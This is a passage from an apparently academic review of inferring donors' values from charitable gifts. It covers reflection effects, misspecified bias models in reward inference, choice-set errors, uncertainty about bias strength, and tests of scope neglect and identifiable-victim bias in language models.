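Caviola and the psychologist Joshua Greene proposed a compromise in which the donor splits her gift between her favourite charity and a highly effective one. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent* (2023), Caviola says that people want to support charities "close to our hearts", but that feelings "are not necessarily a proxy for cost effectiveness". A donor who accepts the split, when she could have given everything to her favourite, seems to want both to support a cause she feels close to and to give effectively.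 Perhaps she gives to her favourite for the warm glow and relies on the other gift to do the good.

A donor may split her gift evenly between two causes without giving them equal weight. Half and half is the easiest compromise to think of, and Chan and Feldman found that people like to spread their gifts over several charities. An experimenter could offer some donors a split between their favourite charity and another that is no more effective. If they were as likely to accept it as donors offered a split with a more effective charity, accepting the original split would be weak evidence of caring about effectiveness.

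### What people say about kidneys

Researchers can ask people to explain their choices instead of inferring what they endorse from the choices they revise. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Standard models of such judgements usually assume that a person has stable preferences and gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight per unit.

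Ten of the 20 participants described thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't express. Some considered fewer facts to make the decision easier, or gave each patient points for favourable facts. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

Explanations like these can help distinguish values from mistakes when choices alone can't. Two people might both ignore every dependent after the first. One thinks the real harm is leaving any child without a parent, and the number of children hardly adds to it. The other finds it tiring to keep track of the numbers. Their choices are identical, but the first person's reason supports treating the threshold as a value, while the second might be glad to have a machine count for her. Keswani and colleagues want models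 to capture people's considered rules and leave out noise in how they apply them, which also requires deciding which parts of an explanation are considered.

Twenty interviews can't show how common each kind of reasoning is, and people sometimes invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. The four who changed their minds may have discovered what they valued all along, or they may have formed a view because an interviewer asked for one. Dold and Schubert's view that people keep learning their preferences would suggest the second explanation, in which case the new opinions can't show that the earlier ones were mistakes.

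### Where second thoughts can mislead

People's conclusions on reflection depend on what prompts them to reflect. Small and colleagues' lesson about identified victims more than halved the average gift to Rokia. But *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* tested five prompts that also asked people to think, and all five increased giving compared with no prompt. One group read a moral argument for giving in the style of the philosopher Peter Singer, another read the measured results of a program that gives poor people cash, and a third read a recipient's testimony. The fourth group imagined being a reasonable donor, and the fifth a suffering recipient.

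Anyone designing a learner that treats gifts made after reflection as the true ones must therefore specify which kind of reflection counts. The learner could use several prompts and count only the revisions that donors make after every prompt, much as Goldin and Reck rely only on people who choose consistently. This is less of a problem in Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because participants pick the rules before they see any conflict between those rules and their choices, though the experimenter still writes the list of rules.

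Reflection does not necessarily correct a gift by taking the feeling out of it. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) compares effective altruists, other exceptional altruists and ordinary adults. In both groups of altruists, people with more empathic ability gave more to effective charities. These are correlations, so empathy may not be the cause, but they are evidence against assuming that a donor's least emotional judgement best reflects her values.

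Joint evaluation is itself a frame, and as Sunstein warned, it can exaggerate whatever differs between the options. If two appeals differ only in the number of children, a donor may feel foolish if she ignores it. An experimenter could measure this pressure with appeals that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the clinics' registration numbers. If donors gave more to the clinic with the higher registration number, their response to the number of children would be less convincing. The opposite rules in the lottery experiment served the same purpose.

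Even a sincere revision may correct less than it seems to. Small and colleagues' lesson closed the gap between gifts to Rokia and gifts to the statistical victims, almost entirely by lowering the gifts to Rokia. A learner that treated the revised gifts as corrected values would lower its estimate of how much donors care about a child relative to their own money. Its estimate of the weight per person in the large group would stay as tiny as before.

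An experimenter could separate the two kinds of correction by giving each donor one sum that must go to charity and another that she may keep or give away. Her division of the first sum shows how she weighs recipients against each other, and the amount she gives from the second shows how she weighs them against herself. She might decide that she divided the first sum badly and move all of it to the larger group, but still think she kept the right amount of the second.

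## What a wrong model of the bias costs

Even after donors reflect on their gifts, it may be unclear how much of a pattern in their giving is bias. A learner that must act can leave the pattern alone or correct it, and either choice may be wrong. The general problem is misspecification, which occurs when the model of behaviour a learner assumes doesn't match how people choose.

### Halving a weight by mistake

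Suppose a donor gives 10 dollars to treat a named child with malaria and 10 dollars to treat an unnamed child with measles. If names have no effect on her gifts, each child has a weight of 10 dollars. A learner that assumes names double gifts (m = 2 in the second view's illustrative model) will halve the malaria gift and give a child with malaria a weight of 5 dollars.

Two programs now cost the same. One would treat 15 children with malaria and the other 10 children with measles. By the donor's values, the malaria program is worth 150 dollars and the measles program 100. The learner values them at 75 and 100, so it funds the measles program, and five fewer children are treated. It would choose to treat 10 children with measles even if the same money could treat 19 with malaria, so the mistake can lose almost half the good the money could do.

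Ignoring a real bias can do just as much harm. If names do double this donor's gifts, her true weight on a child with malaria is only 5 dollars. A learner that treats her gifts as unbiased will fund the malaria program, which is worth 75 dollars by her values, and turn down one worth 100. Neither mistake is safer in itself, so whether to correct for a bias depends on how likely each mistake is. For names, the failed replications make overcorrection more likely.

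Mistakes about numbers can be much larger. Suppose a donor's concern grows with the square root of the number of patients, and this γ of 0.5 is part of what she values. A learner that treats it as a bias, scales up from a single patient and sets γ to 1 will overstate her concern for 10,000 patients by a factor of 100. If she actually values every patient equally and the learner keeps γ at 0.5, it will understate her concern by the same factor. An error in γ grows with the number of patients a program treats, while an error in m stays the same size.

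### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody knows a real donor's reward function, so researchers can't check a learner's estimate against it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose values and biases they had chosen. They started with a perfect planner, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, and changed one part of the calculation at a time.

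| Part of the calculation | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random errors that follow the Boltzmann rule |
| Beliefs about what an action leads to | Overestimating one's control; optimism or pessimism |
| The perceived size of a reward | "Prospect Bias", which compresses large rewards and can give losses extra weight |
| Adding up rewards over time | Counting the most intense moment instead of the total |
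| The value of the future | A low discount factor; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

Prospect Bias is the closest of these to scope neglect. In it, a gain of r feels like ln(1 + r), so gains of 10 and 1,000 feel like 2.4 and 6.9.

In the main test, each simulated person moved through small random worlds with ten situations and two possible actions per situation. The learner observed up to 30 steps and had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. At first, it was given an exact model of how the person planned. For every bias except Prospect Bias, there was at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person.

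This is possible because biased behaviour can depend more on a person's values than unbiased behaviour does. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed, so watching her gave the learner almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her gave the learner about one bit of information, enough to cut four possible reward functions to two.

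Random errors can also help a learner infer preferences. A donor who always picks the better of two appeals reveals only which one she prefers. Nora chose the photographed child 73 times in a hundred, so a learner who knows how noisy her choices are can also infer how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices can be fully informative in cases where perfectly rational choices are uninformative.

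The results are less encouraging for flat giving, because Prospect Bias, the bias most like scope neglect, was the exception. Prospect Bias also changes how people weigh losses, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of compression. But as with Benkert and Netzer's donors of limited sensitivity, even a learner with the right model can't infer from completely flat gifts how much the number matters.

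The learner did far worse when it assumed a biased person was Boltzmann-rational. In some cases it would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its prior, which gave each of the 64 reward functions an equal chance. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The learner assumes she considered both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Similarly, a system that began by giving every patient equal weight could end up further from a donor's values after learning from her gifts.

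An approximate model of the bias often helped. A learner given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Even a learner that assumed one kind of short-sightedness when the simulated people had another did better. But the people in these simulations were biased, so the results don't measure the harm from correcting a bias that doesn't exist, which is the main danger with names.

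### When small errors stay small

Every model of donors will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values, except under certain conditions.

Their bad case can be adapted to charity. A donor can split 100 dollars in any proportion between a local clinic and a distant one. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, sees her send all 100 dollars to the distant clinic, and concludes that she strongly favours it. In fact she strongly favours the local clinic, but an odd bias makes her a billion times as likely as the model predicts to give the distant clinic an amount extremely close to 100 dollars. That range can be so narrow that she still hardly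 ever chooses an amount in it. The learner's model of how she chooses is then almost perfect, but the learner gets her preference backwards because the only gift it has seen falls within that range.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a bias is possible for any set of observations, provided that people can vary their actions continuously. However small the model's error, the squared error in the inferred values can exceed half its maximum possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the choices the learner observed. A donor's biases don't depend on which of her gifts a researcher recorded.

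The condition that rules out this case is *strong log-concavity*. Take any choice a person might make and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ, the number that describes her values. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Each choice then points towards a single region of possible values. If both the real person and the learner's model meet this condition, then

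average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ̂ is the learner's estimate of θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the learner's model predicts a person's choices when it is given her true values. It is zero for a perfect model.

The bound holds because the learner picks the θ̂ that best fits the data. If its model is nearly right, the true θ already fits almost as well as possible, so moving to θ̂ improves the fit only slightly. When the curve bends sharply, such a small improvement means that θ̂ is close to θ. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the largest error it allows requires reducing D by a factor of four.

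When giving is flat, gifts hardly respond to a weight, so the curve hardly bends, c is small, and the bound is too loose to be useful. For a Boltzmann-rational donor choosing between two appeals at close to even odds, a tenfold weaker response makes c about a hundred times smaller and the bound about a hundred times looser.

The condition can also fail for ordinary reasons. Someone may refuse an appeal because she doesn't care about the cause, or because she cares so much that she has already given all she can to it. Refusal is then likely at low and high values of θ but not in between. Hong and colleagues give a similar example of a walker whose best move is to step up at low and high values but not at middling ones.

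In their experiments, small errors in the model of the bias led to small errors in the inferred values. In simulated grids, a learner inferred the reward at a goal from people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of a landing pad from a simulated player who either misjudged the spacecraft's engines or was still learning to fly.

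Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the true model of human play. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its assumptions moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the estimate.

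This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and the experimenters had set that number. A donor's values include many weights, and there are no known correct weights to check the inferred ones against.

### A guarantee for every possible reward function

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They ask when a learner is guaranteed to infer roughly the right values, whatever the person's reward function is. They treat two reward functions as identical if both rank all possible policies in the same order, and as far apart if the rankings are very different.

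For models such as Boltzmann-rational choice, an error in the model is provably tolerable exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with slightly different values. A donor who gives twice as much when the recipient is named behaves like an unbiased donor who puts twice as much weight on the welfare of named people. So ignoring her bias is tolerable only if doubling that weight counts as a slight change.

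They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee good results if its predictions may be even slightly wrong. Suppose one donor chooses clinic A 50.25 percent of the time and another 49.75 percent. These donors have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the model can make a learner mistake one for the other.

If the first donor barely cares which clinic gets the money, this mistake does her little harm. But she may have a strong preference that random errors mostly hide, and the learner can't distinguish these cases without an estimate of how noisy her choices are. People who give about the same amount regardless of the number of birds, as in the bird survey, are close to this situation, so even a small bias could reverse what a learner infers about the value of additional birds.

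Skalse and Abate find the same sensitivity to errors in assumptions about how much a person discounts the future. For example, a donor might get 1,000 units of pleasure today from pledging a gift and bear a cost of 1,100 units when she pays it next month. If she values next month's units at 90 percent of today's, pledging is worth 1,000 − 990, or 10 units. If a learner is given the pleasure figure and correctly infers the 10 units from her behaviour, but assumes 92 percent, it will infer a cost of about 1,076. A system that uses this cost and also discounts at 92 percent would advise her to pledge, even though her true cost makes pledging worth −12 units at that rate.

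A small error about what the person expects her actions to lead to can do similar damage. But a wrong assumption about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person is doesn't change the ranking, because it scales all her inferred values by the same factor.

The optimistic and pessimistic results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
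|---|---|---|
| Error in the inferred values | Squared distance between the numbers that describe two reward functions | Difference in how two reward functions rank policies |
| Ambiguity in the data | One reward function fits best | Several reward functions may fit equally well |
| How choices depend on values | Strong log-concavity | No such condition |
| What the result covers | The average over possible data sets, given the person's true values | Every reward function the learner considers possible |

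Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance can be tiny between reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders and enormous between ones that rank them identically. They also think real data seldom single out one reward function, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. These objections are fair, but their own guarantee has to cover strange values, such as those that give the pledge a huge pleasure and a huge cost that almost cancel. They accept that excluding such reward functions might soften their results, as long as the true one isn't excluded too.

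The optimistic bound seems the better guide for a system that must infer only a few weights, provided that gifts respond clearly to those weights. Gifts that barely change with the number of patients don't meet this condition.

### Charities that never asked

A learner can also be wrong about which options a donor had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

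Donors mostly choose among the charities that ask them. Suppose a hospital and a museum each write to a woman every month, and she gives to one of them. A gift is worth 2 units to her if it goes to the hospital, 1 if it goes to the museum, and 10 if it goes to a malaria charity that has never written to her. After a hundred months, she will have given to the hospital about 73 times and to the malaria charity not at all. A learner that sets α to 1 and assumes she considered every registered charity will infer that the malaria charity is worth at least 3 units less to her than the hospital, when it is actually worth 8 units more.

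A list that includes the malaria charity but leaves out the museum can be worse. From a single gift to the hospital, the learner infers that she prefers the hospital to the malaria charity, and so ranks the worst option on its list as the best. Only a later gift to the museum would show that the list was wrong.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids, where they measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong list of a person's options. In cases where the best option was missing from the person's real choices, the average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list included all of those choices and more. When the two lists only partly overlapped, the average loss was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. The typical loss was zero because a wrong list often didn't change the robot's plan, so a few runs with very large losses account for much of the average.

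They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a long list. This helps avoid the worst case, but assuming a long list also made the malaria charity's absence look like a rejection. A record of the appeals each donor received and opened is a better source. Without such a record, a learner shouldn't treat a missing gift as evidence of a low weight.

### Being unsure about the size of the bias

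A learner can assign probabilities to several values of m and average the resulting weights. For the donor who gave 10 dollars for a named child with malaria, suppose it assigns an 80 percent probability that names have no effect and a 20 percent probability that they double gifts. The average weight is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 dollars.

With a weight of 9, the system values treating 15 children with malaria at 135 dollars and funds that program, which is the right choice if names have no effect. In that case it loses at most a tenth of the good its money could do, while a learner certain that names double gifts can lose almost half. But if names do double gifts, the system can still lose up to 44 percent.

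The probabilities also show when more evidence would be useful. If the choice is between 25 children with malaria and 10 with measles, the malaria program is better for any m below 2.5, so the learner needn't investigate further. If the choice is between 15 and 10, the malaria program is better only for m below 1.5, so the charity might test its letters on its own donors before spending the money.

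But a distribution protects only against the possibilities it includes. If a learner assigns probability only to m = 1 and m = 2, no amount of giving data will let it infer that m is below 1, as m seemed to be for the Russian children in Majumder and colleagues' experiment.

Averaging works much less well when the bias concerns the number of people helped. Suppose a donor gives 10 dollars whether her gift helps one child or a thousand. The learner assigns a 90 percent probability to this expressing her values, and a 10 percent probability to her valuing every child equally but having feelings that don't grow in proportion to the number of children.

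If it treats her gift for one child as accurate, the thousand are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009 dollars, about a hundred times as much as the one. If it treats her gift for the thousand as accurate, the one child is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 9 dollars, so the thousand are worth about 1.1 times as much. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which gift is treated as accurate.

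The learner could also assign probabilities to reference points. But it can't use the donor's gifts to revise those probabilities or the 90 and 10 percent, so all of them remain the builder's judgement.

### Language models as stand-ins for donors

Someone building such a system might ask a language model how to weigh people's welfare, or use one to predict what donors would give. These models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up scope neglect and the identifiable victim effect. Researchers published several relevant tests in 2026, but none is sound enough to show whether the models reproduce donors' behavior.

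In the most direct test, *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) told 16 models to act as evaluators for a philanthropic organisation and allocate up to five hypothetical dollars. Over almost 52,000 trials, identified victims received on average 0.22 standard deviations more than statistical ones, though the direction varied by model. The effect reached 1.56 in models trained to follow instructions, but some models trained to reason favoured statistical victims by as much as 0.85. Asking models to think step by step raised the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, and only asking them to reason like utilitarians reliably removed it. Raiyan also reports "perfect quantity neglect".

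Raiyan's study is a preprint still under review, and its design has weaknesses. A model that always allocates five dollars can't favour anyone, and thousands of trials with 16 models aren't the same as thousands of independent donors. The experiments also adapt famous studies that are probably in the models' training data, so a model may reproduce the published effect even if real donors hardly show it. A learner that relied on the model's predictions would then correct real gifts for a bias they don't contain.

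The way a test presents its options can also change the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help, with names that suggested the claimant's race and gender. Models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. Models mostly split $10,000 equally between requests that differed only in the name, but the racial gap in allocations rose from $36 to $121 when the stories also differed, which made the test less obvious.

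Lukk wasn't testing the identifiable victim effect, but a model that treats a named and an unnamed child equally in an obvious comparison might not do so in ordinary use. Models did strongly reproduce a different human pattern, giving more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who seemed responsible for it.

The evidence on numbers is even less direct. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an informal test of OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo, found scope insensitivity in the sums the model suggested for solving problems of different sizes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted curves to nine newer models' ratings of how good or bad outcomes would feel, and found exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The outcomes were gains and losses of up to £12, not lives, so these exponents are only indirect evidence of a very low γ.

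*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, has a fitted utility of 2.27 for saving 2 humans and 2.91 for saving 60. Dividing these numbers wouldn't give a ratio of welfare weights, because the zero point of such a scale is usually arbitrary. The paper's subtitle also refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so even a well-measured utility may be a poor guide to what a model does.

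A better test would vary the name and the number of victims separately, in new appeals that the models can't have read about. Researchers would send the same appeals to real donors and compare the models' allocations with what the donors gave.
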